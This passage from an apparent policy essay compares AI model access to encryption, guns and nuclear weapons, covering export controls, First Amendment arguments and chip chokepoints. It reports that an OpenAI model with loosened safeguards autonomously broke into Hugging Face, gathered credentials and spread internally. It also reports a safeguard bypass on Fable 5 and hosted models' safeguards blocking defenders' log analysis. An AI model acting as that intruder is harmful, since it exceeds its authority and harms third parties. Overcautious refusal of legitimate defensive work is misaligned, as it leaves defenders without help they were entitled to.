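| Scarce inputs | None beyond a computer and a skilled programmer | A very expensive training run, and costly hardware to run the largest models |
| Available substitutes | Hundreds of foreign products | Other open models, usually months behind the best closed ones |
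| Offense-defense balance | Mainly protects the user, including criminals who have something to hide | Helps both attackers and defenders |
| Breadth of ordinary use | Shopping, banking and private messages | Very broad, from programming to medicine |
| Visibility of possession or use | Outsiders can often see that a message is encrypted but can't read it | Outsiders can't see what people do on their own computers |

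The comparison appeals to many people because of the similarities in the first two rows. Once encryption software or an AI model is on the internet, people can send it across borders for free, and nobody can get it back.

The third row matters most for whether a government can prevent publication. Snuffle's source code fits on fewer than four printed pages, and activists printed the RSA algorithm on T-shirts. Anyone who understood the published mathematics could write a working program from scratch, so the government would have had to stop people from sharing knowledge. Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand to a page. Someone who knew exactly how Moonshot designed the model still could not reproduce it without paying for a comparable training run.

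Very few organizations can build the most powerful AI models, so a government that wants to restrict these models has far fewer developers to watch than it did with encryption. This makes control more feasible, but only within the government's own borders. American law could not make Moonshot keep its weights private, just as it could not reach foreign encryption companies in the 1990s.

Encryption is also unusual in that it mainly protects the person who uses it. Encrypting a message harms others only indirectly, when police and intelligence agencies lose information they could have used to stop a crime. A government that weakens encryption exposes honest users along with criminals, as happened with FREAK, so security was a strong argument for lifting the controls. A model that can break into a company's network could be used to harm other people, and keeping it from a criminal doesn't make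 those people less safe.

Supporters of openness answer with the example of the Clipper chip. They argue that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen encryption that the police could open, so the plan would have weakened security only for law-abiding users. *America Should Out-Open China*, published by the cryptocurrency lobbying group Coin Center, applies this argument to AI, claiming that "safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers" do harm. Its example is Hugging Face, which relied on the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack on its systems.

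The argument against Clipper worked because criminals already had PGP, which was free and at least as strong. But attackers who can't use the best closed AI model have to settle for one that is months older, so restrictions put them at a disadvantage for that period, provided that defenders can use the better model. Defenders at Hugging Face couldn't, and vetted access is meant to solve that problem.

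LMG Security (2026), a consulting firm, draws a more practical lesson from the Crypto Wars and advises companies to assume that attackers already have equally good AI, whatever the export rules are. This is sensible for anyone defending a network, since overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one. But it isn't evidence that restrictions achieve nothing, given the gap AISI measured between open and closed models.

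### The export order of June 2026

The Crypto Wars became a popular comparison again in June 2026, when the US government used export law to restrict two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

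Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

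Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every such trick, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules.

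Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, reports that in later tests several weaker models found the same software flaws Fable had found in the Amazon report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was minor. But these results concern marginal risk, which is the right thing to measure, and the government published no evidence of its own when it issued the order.

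On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

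The legal basis for the order was weak in places. The Commerce Department often uses private letters of this kind to tell American companies that they need a license for a particular sale, such as chip equipment to China. But an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the software itself stays where it is. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

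One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. When the government lifted the order, the court had less reason to decide whether it had been lawful, much as had happened in Bernstein's case.

Foreign reactions also recalled the 1990s, when American software companies complained that buyers would turn to foreign encryption. On June 13, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run without regard to borders. The Japanese company Sakana offered a model "without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that other governments and businesses learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI. Z.ai must have been building GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order affected how the company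 sold the model, not whether it existed. But customers who lost their service overnight have good reason to want a model that no one else can shut off.

### Why no order could have recalled published weights

The government needed to send only one letter for the order to work within hours, because every request to Fable went through computers that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic is an American company that has to obey American law.

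If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on June 9, people in many countries would have had copies by June 12, and most of them would have had no duty to obey the Commerce Department. Kimi K2.7's weights were already public. It could produce the same results that had alarmed the government, and anyone could download it throughout the 18 days when Fable was under control.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is just before an American developer publishes a model, when the government could require a license, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s. After publication, the remaining chokepoints are companies that rent out access to the model and, less directly, suppliers of the chips needed to run it. The government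 could also let developers release weights only to people who prove their identity, but an article in Just Security objects that such checks would destroy what makes a model open.

The Biden administration declined to use the first chokepoint. In January 2025, a week before it left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on this exemption, calls it odd that the government would restrict models that companies kept private but not models that anyone could get.

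Exempting open models from the license requirement made some sense. They were weaker than the best closed models, and a license requirement would have been useless for weights that were already on the internet. The exemption was harder to defend for unpublished models, because a developer that needed a license to send its weights to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

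This was more lenient than the treatment of encryption in the 1990s. American export law generally exempts software that is already public, but the government had specifically denied encryption that exemption. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than the rule would have. Its order to Anthropic controlled people's use of a model whose weights never left the company, whereas the rule would have controlled the transfer of weights.

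### Are weights protected speech?

If publishing weights is speech, an American law that required a license to publish them would face the objection that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. No court decision has settled whether publishing weights is speech. Those who think weights deserve protection start from the encryption cases. The judges in Junger's case compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges in Bernstein's case rejected the government's argument that code loses its protection because a computer can run it.

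Others base the case for free-speech protection on the expressive purpose of language models. An article in Lawfare describes them as models of expressive activity and a form of "pure speech", which would mean the government had to meet the strictest constitutional test before restricting them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends a related position, that the text a model produces is speech. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants someone to bring a test case. He has little faith in the old slogan that code is speech, but thinks it should matter a good deal that the technology is a large *language* model.

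The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes the fullest case against protection in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He points out that people write source code partly for other people to read, while even an expert can't learn anything from reading a list of weights. Weights are closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and the judges in Bernstein's case expressly declined to say whether object code is speech. Rozenshtein also borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that a padlock isn't speech even though handing one over may be the best way to teach someone how it works.

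He allows for some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game by calling it machine code, and it might likewise violate people's rights if it kept them from using AI models at all. But most people use models through an online service, so they don't need the weights.

This last point is less convincing for researchers who study how models work internally, because they treat the weights as an object of study, something like a scientific data set. Rozenshtein considers that comparison but argues that people mostly use weights to run the model. He is probably right about most downloads, so a court might protect some releases and not others.

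In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a second group of lawyers reached a similar view of SB 1047, a California bill that critics had attacked as censorship. The lawyers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objection to it was weak.

Even if weights are speech, the government may still restrict them for a good enough reason. In 2001 another appeals court held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but it upheld a ban on distributing the program anyway. Under the test in Junger's case, the government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly and substantially reduce it. The government might be able to show this for a model with a new and dangerous ability. It would be much harder if people could already download an equally capable model from a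 Chinese company, so the constitutional question depends partly on marginal risk.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion is a useful guide to what these might be, because the judges explained which features of the encryption rules they could not accept. A law without those faults would set specific criteria for refusing a license and a short deadline for deciding, and it would let developers challenge a refusal promptly in court. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its letter on June 12.

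## Is access to AI models like access to guns?

Unlike encryption, which mainly protects the person who uses it, a gun protects its owner only by threatening or injuring someone else, and it works just as well for an attacker. People who compare AI models to guns usually have both defense and attack in mind, especially when a model can break into computer systems. They draw opposite conclusions about policy from the comparison because they disagree about guns.

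### An argument about guns

On July 28, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that everyone should have access to "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He called a balance of power the foundation of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Three days later, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute responded in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026). He began with the American gun-rights slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, and asked readers to imagine giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping the good ones would outshoot the bad.

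Wroe expected readers to find this absurd, but Tom Knighton, a writer for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, did not. In *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere*, Knighton (2026) replied that if this was Wroe's best argument, everyone should have AI, "even our pets". He objected that gun death statistics lump together suicides, accidents, murders and justified killings. He contrasted them with the number of times Americans use guns in self-defense, which he put at between 500,000 and a couple of million a year.

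An analogy is supposed to help people draw conclusions about an unfamiliar case from one they understand. Wroe and Knighton agreed that access to AI models is like access to guns, but they disagreed about what happens when many people have guns, so the comparison only brought that old disagreement into the debate about AI. Wroe's article, also published by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*, makes better arguments that don't depend on guns. One is that even if attackers and defenders eventually reach a balance, there might first be a period of very damaging cyberattacks.

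The gun comparison also combines four claims: that bans disarm only the law-abiding, that armed defenders deter attackers, that the user is to blame and not the maker, and that private ownership guards against tyranny. Someone can accept one and reject the rest, and whether each holds for AI depends on different facts about AI.

### Do restrictions disarm only the law-abiding?

Opponents of gun control argue that criminals ignore gun laws, so a ban takes guns only from responsible people. The argument has some force in the United States, where civilians already own roughly 400 million guns. Guns can last for decades, so even if the law restricted new sales, criminals could still steal existing guns or buy them privately.

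For the same to be true of AI, attackers would have to be able to get an equally capable model elsewhere if a developer kept its model's weights private. They can do so when existing open-weight models already have the ability they want. But when only one or two closed models have it, no copies are already in circulation, so attackers have to get past the developer's safeguards, steal the weights, or wait for an open model to catch up. AISI estimates that catching up takes four to seven months for cyberattack abilities.

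Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* compares a secret AI project to a large illegal gun factory, which is hard to hide for long, and accepts that regulating big data centers might slow AI for a while. But it argues that cheaper computing will eventually make such controls ineffective, much as 3D printers let people make guns without a factory. If so, the value of these controls depends on how defenders use the extra time.

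The history of 3D-printed guns is relevant because a gun design, like a model's weights, is a file. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published the design of the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that fires one shot. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the file down because posting it might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

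Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow publication. A group of states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the day before it would have taken effect. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which still required a license to post ready-to-print gun files online. The states tried to stop the transfer too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing that decision.

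New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gun makers. Defense Distributed challenged the law as censorship. In 2026 another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case, holding that computer code does not automatically count as protected speech. Governments have mostly kept their legal power to restrict gun files, but they never managed to remove the Liberator's files from circulation.

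Governments have more practical control over physical parts. People build most untraceable "ghost guns" from kits, which sellers used to ship without serial numbers or background checks. One person with no experience of a particular kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. A 2022 federal rule applied the ordinary requirements for gun sales to many of these kits, and the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

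A design file for a gun is harmless until somebody makes the gun, so the government can intervene at manufacturing as well as when the file is shared. Model weights don't have to be manufactured into anything before use. The largest models do need expensive hardware, so companies that rent it out can serve as a similar point of control, but a model that runs on an ordinary computer is ready to use once downloaded.

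### Do armed defenders deter attackers?

Defenders of gun ownership say that guns prevent crime because victims use them to fight off attackers and criminals hold back in case a victim is armed. Researchers have studied both claims for decades and have had more success with the second.

Estimates of how often Americans use guns in self-defense range from 60,000 to 2.5 million times a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recently went back to quoting that full range, according to the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA, 2026).

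Most of the gap between estimates of defensive gun use comes from how surveys ask the question. The government's crime victimization survey first asks whether people have been victims of a crime, then asks only those who say yes how they protected themselves. That method gives about 108,000 defensive gun uses a year. Smaller telephone surveys that ask everyone directly about using a gun in self-defense have given estimates as high as 2.5 million.

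*Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of one such telephone survey, explains how a few wrong answers can inflate the count of a rare event. Suppose one adult in a thousand used a gun in self-defense last year. If all of them hide it, the survey misses 0.1 percent of adults. But if 1 percent of the others wrongly say yes, because they misremember the date or exaggerate a quarrel, the survey adds nearly ten times as many false cases as there are real ones. Among the roughly 190 million American adults of the early 1990s, that would have been about 1.9 million false cases.

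The victimization survey probably undercounts defensive gun use, since it misses people who fought off a threat but don't think of themselves as crime victims. The Trace (2022) reports that the research organization RAND called the 2.5 million estimate "not plausible" but thought the government's figure was likely too low. Researchers also disagree about what counts as defensive use. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) found that estimates differed by a factor of 22 or more and suggested that the lack of a clear definition might be the main obstacle to measuring it.

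More surveys have not settled how often people use guns in self-defense. *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating—and Politically Incorrect*, in the NRA magazine American Rifleman, reports an estimate of 2.2 million defensive uses a year from a 2026 survey, up from 1.67 million in 2021. In the earlier survey, the defender fired no shot in 82 percent of incidents. Everytown, a gun-control group, puts the total at about 69,000. Knighton's lower figure of 500,000 leaves out the low estimates.

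Even an exact count would not show whether guns make people safer. Two people in an argument may each believe they were defending themselves, and surveys miss criminals who stay home because they fear armed victims. Changes in the law provide a better test. Many states have adopted "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give anyone who meets basic conditions a permit to carry a hidden gun, and 29 states have dropped the permit requirement since 2013. If armed citizens deter criminals, violent crime should fall after such changes.

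In the late 1990s the economist John Lott reported that "shall-issue" laws, which make it easier to get a permit to carry a concealed gun, deterred violent crime. The National Research Council reviewed that research and found the results too sensitive to small changes in the statistical model to show an effect in either direction. Later evidence has mostly gone against deterrence. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) says that states adopted these laws believing they would reduce violence, but that a growing body of research suggests they increase it.

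One study compared 47 large cities between 1979 and 2019. After shall-issue laws, violent gun crime was 29 percent higher, gun theft was 35 percent higher, and the rate at which police solved violent crimes was 13 percent lower, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association. About two-thirds of the increase in violent crime came from stolen guns and weaker policing. Arming permit holders thus helped criminals, even when the permit holders did nothing wrong.

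The newest evidence is about laws that let people carry guns without a permit. Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2026), which she describes in *Guns in Public*, studied eleven states that adopted such laws between 2015 and 2019, comparing monthly figures from thousands of police agencies in states with and without the change. In the first year, violent crime rose by about 7 percent and assaults with guns by about 12 percent. Assaults with other weapons did not change significantly, which makes a general crime wave an unlikely explanation. But the states were less urban than average, and the study covers only one year. Earlier work on permitless carry had found mixed effects or none.

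This research weakens the slogan about good guys with guns, but it has little bearing on AI. Deterrence requires an attacker who fears getting hurt, but hackers often work from other countries under false names, and a company's defensive model can't injure them. The model may be able to detect an intrusion, limit the damage and repair the weakness. The case for giving defenders AI therefore depends on how well it does this.

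### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's response to a July 2026 break-in has become the standard example of a "good guy with AI". The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI agent acting without human direction used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of language models that sort real threats from routine security alerts.

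To find out what the intruder had done, staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

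Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders "need the same capabilities" as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the safeguards had impaired defense and that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks Chinese models would do anyway.

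OpenAI admitted that one of its own models was the attacker, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on July 21. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to test its hacking skills. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that the same kind of safeguard then stopped Hugging Face from investigating.

The incident is strong evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt defenders when they most need help. It also shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every attack, since nobody outside OpenAI had to obtain this model for it to do harm. But it doesn't show that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. GLM-5.2 was far behind the best American models in AISI's simulated attack, but it could still explain the break-in from a log, which is a different task from carrying one out.

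In an essay that Meta published on August 10, Zuckerberg cited the case as an example of companies relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analyzing the attack but doesn't say the model repaired anything. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Vetted access to closed models could meet much of the same need, though Hugging Face would then have sent the credentials in the log to another company.

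Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has its own AI engineers and powerful computers. A hospital or a small town might not have had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 or anyone who knew how to use it. A security company with a good model may help them more than the right to download one.

### Guarding one building or repairing every lock

The best reason to expect wider access to AI to do more for defense than wider access to guns is that a fix found with AI can be shared. Someone who uses a model to find a flaw in a widely used program, and gets it repaired, protects everyone who installs the update. Guns have no equivalent, since an armed guard protects only the people nearby.

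Zuckerberg builds his argument on this possibility. If one person had a superintelligent hacker, he writes, that person could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, the same AI systems would find and repair the flaws. He may be right in the long run, but an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a repair has to wait for maintainers who already have too many reports and users who install updates late. Wroe and Bassi argue in *Running amok* that a rapid flood of weapons favors attackers over defenders for a similar reason.

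Unlike a person with a gun, a single attacker with an AI model can also multiply their efforts by running many copies of it against thousands of companies at once.

| Feature | A gun | A powerful open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | The price of another gun | Almost nothing |
| Possibility of recall | Difficult but possible: Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns after a massacre in 1996 | None once the weights are public |
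| Scarce inputs | Few, though a gun needs parts and ammunition | A very expensive training run, and costly hardware for the largest models |
| Available substitutes | Hundreds of millions of other guns in the United States | Other open models, usually months behind the best closed ones |
| Offense-defense balance | More carrying in public seems to increase violence | Unsettled: attackers can act sooner, but one repair can protect millions |
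| Breadth of ordinary use | Self-defense, hunting and sport | Very broad, from programming to medicine |
| Visibility of possession or use | Serial numbers and dealers' records identify many guns | Nobody keeps a list of who has a copy |

The differences between models and guns support conflicting policies. Models have many ordinary uses, so restricting them sacrifices more than restricting guns does. But a released model can be copied freely and can't be recalled, so a mistaken release is harder to correct.

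Zuckerberg's own plan doesn't quite give everyone equal access either. He says the people who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources than the criminals. He expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models, and he wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can repair critical systems early. This is more like giving the police a head start than arming everyone. Wroe notes that Zuckerberg also treats biological threats separately, which suggests he doesn't trust a balance of power to handle every danger.

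### Who is responsible, the user or the maker?

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" means that the shooter is to blame. American law partly reflects this view. In the late 1990s, dozens of cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act doesn't protect a company that sells a defective gun or knowingly breaks laws on sales or marketing.

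Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the exception for marketing laws to sue Remington, and its insurers paid $73 million in 2022. But the Supreme Court read another part of the same exception narrowly in June 2025. Mexico had accused Smith & Wesson and other companies of helping traffickers by supplying dealers who sold them guns. The justices unanimously threw out the case because knowing that some dealers broke the law was not enough, and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers intended to assist illegal sales.

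The same principle would suit AI only if the user decided on the harm and the developer had no reasonable way to prevent it. Neither condition is reliably true. A company that runs a closed model handles every request and can refuse some of them, so it resembles a firing range more than a gun factory. A company that publishes weights gives up that control, but it does so voluntarily and can test the model first. And when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had told it to, so there was no criminal user to blame.

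The legal shield for gun makers is also an exception in American law. Carmakers and drug companies have no such broad protection, and neither do AI developers under federal law. Congress gave it to gun makers partly because it feared that lawsuits would destroy a legal industry that serves a constitutional right. Someone who wants the same rule for AI would have to argue for it on similar grounds, because "we don't blame gun makers" only describes what Congress decided about guns and isn't a reason to do the same for AI.

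Liability can also encourage makers to design safer products. *Technologies of Violence*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes safety switches, which date from the 1880s, and "smart" guns that only an authorized person can fire. A developer can similarly limit a hosted model to approved users. It can't do this for published weights, because anyone who has them can remove any lock it adds.

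### Does ownership guard against tyranny?

Some Americans value private guns mainly as a check on the government. Zuckerberg makes a similar argument about AI, warning that a free society can become a totalitarian one if the government's power grows too far beyond that of individuals. Coin Center accepts that open models will help some criminals but considers concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates".

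Wide access to AI models protects citizens from their government only if citizens' use of the models restrains the government more than its own use strengthens it. A government can download open weights too, and it has far more computers to run them on. Zuckerberg relies on that advantage when he explains how the police will keep criminals in check. A state could be strong enough to stop criminals and still too weak to dominate its citizens, but wide access to models doesn't guarantee that outcome.

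In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation reports that his organization has helped dozens of activists use AI to build tools such as apps for the families of jailed dissidents. A company that runs a closed model can read its customers' requests, and a government can demand them. Many activists also lack a bank card that such a company will accept. A model on their own computer avoids both problems, though Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

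In these examples the model protects people by keeping their plans private, so it works more like encryption than like a gun. An activist organizing a protest doesn't need a model that can break into a power company. Gladstein therefore makes a strong case for publishing capable models in general, but a weak one for publishing a model with a new and dangerous ability.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when it is uncertain whether anyone can control the systems themselves. Guns don't raise this problem because their owners can control them. Publishing a model's weights would let more researchers look for ways to control it, but it would also put a model that nobody fully controls on many more computers.

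## Is releasing a model like spreading nuclear weapons?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often hope that governments can limit the spread of AI in the same way. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb largely by controlling the material needed to build it, which is scarce and hard to produce unnoticed. Advanced chips play a partly similar role in making an AI model, so the comparison gives some support to controlling chips. It is much less useful for deciding how to handle published weights, because anyone can copy them without the chips that trained the model.

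### Secrets, chips and finished models

In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen accused another investor, Vinod Khosla, of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project", the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla thought AI mattered even more for national security, because the United States had to win a "tech economic war" with China. He also had a financial stake in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, through his firm's $50 million investment in 2019.

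Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 were like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, OpenAI would need strict background checks, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. He thought the leading labs' actual security was like "swiss cheese" and assumed China was downloading their work every night. He then called the idea absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". Khosla took the security point seriously and agreed that the government should require and help provide protection for the most advanced AI.

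Poor security at the labs weakens the case for trying to keep models secret from China, but it doesn't make publishing them harmless. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has little reason to share it with criminals, whereas publication makes it available to everyone.

Other people have compared the finished model, not the research behind it, to a bomb. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, likened open-sourcing big models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig disputed the argument that openness brings security, saying that nobody tried to prevent nuclear annihilation by giving every country a bomb.

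Dario Amodei's best-known nuclear comparison was about chips. The US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei called such sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, he added a seller who brags that Boeing made the missile casings, to mock the argument that America wins when Chinese companies build their AI on American chips. Nvidia was a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

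Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the comparison "lunacy" in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel offered a more careful version, in which computing power, like enriched uranium, has both good and bad uses, Huang called it "a lousy analogy". At Stanford in May, he said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his children but wouldn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). In July he urged policymakers not to restrict AI because of scenarios that haven't happened, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

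Khosla was talking about secrets, Hinton about finished models, and Amodei and Huang about chips. Patel's version is the most exact, because a chip, like uranium, can go into harmless or dangerous things. Huang's remark about his children is a fair answer to Amodei but not to Patel. Uranium also has ordinary uses, and governments control it according to how enriched it is, since most power plants run on a grade that can't make a bomb. American export rules similarly restrict mainly the powerful chips in data centers, not the graphics cards in most home computers.

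In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei argues that the best analogy for now is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies make them badly. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps soon, and that governments might then need harsher rules. He also expects AI to change relations between countries as much as nuclear weapons did, or more. Like Amodei, someone can accept the nuclear comparison for chips or world politics without applying it to the release of current models.

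### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes a large industrial effort and specialized equipment that few companies sell. The material is also radioactive, so inspectors can measure it and look for traces of undeclared work. A government that knows how to design a bomb still has to get the material, which gives other governments time to notice and respond.

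Secrecy has been a weaker barrier. Soviet spies obtained designs from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that even wartime security would not keep rival AI developers far behind. He therefore warns against leaving safety research until a very powerful system is almost built and relying on secrecy for enough time to finish the research.

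In 1964 an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. In the 1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced a cruder design to show how much information was already public. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A and removed the report from circulation, according to Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*. Neither project had nuclear material, so neither could produce a weapon.

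A 1979 court case tested whether the government could keep knowledge of nuclear weapons design secret. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work by Howard Morland, who had relied on interviews and unclassified sources. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, a principle lawyers call "born secret". A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

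Nuclear secrecy may still have been useful despite these cases, because a design on paper still has to be built and tested, and governments have kept many manufacturing details secret. But when secrecy failed, a physical barrier remained. A reader of Morland's article who had no plutonium could not build a weapon.

Someone who reads a paper on how to train a model still needs chips, data and a large budget to build one, just as a reader of Howard Morland's 1979 article on hydrogen bomb design would still have needed nuclear material to build a bomb. Someone who downloads published weights doesn't face that barrier, because the file is the working product. The claim "AI isn't nukes, it's math" leaves out this difference, since a developer who publishes weights gives away the result of an expensive industrial process as well as some mathematics.

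### Chips as a chokepoint

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on unusually few companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He argues that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that those years matter most.

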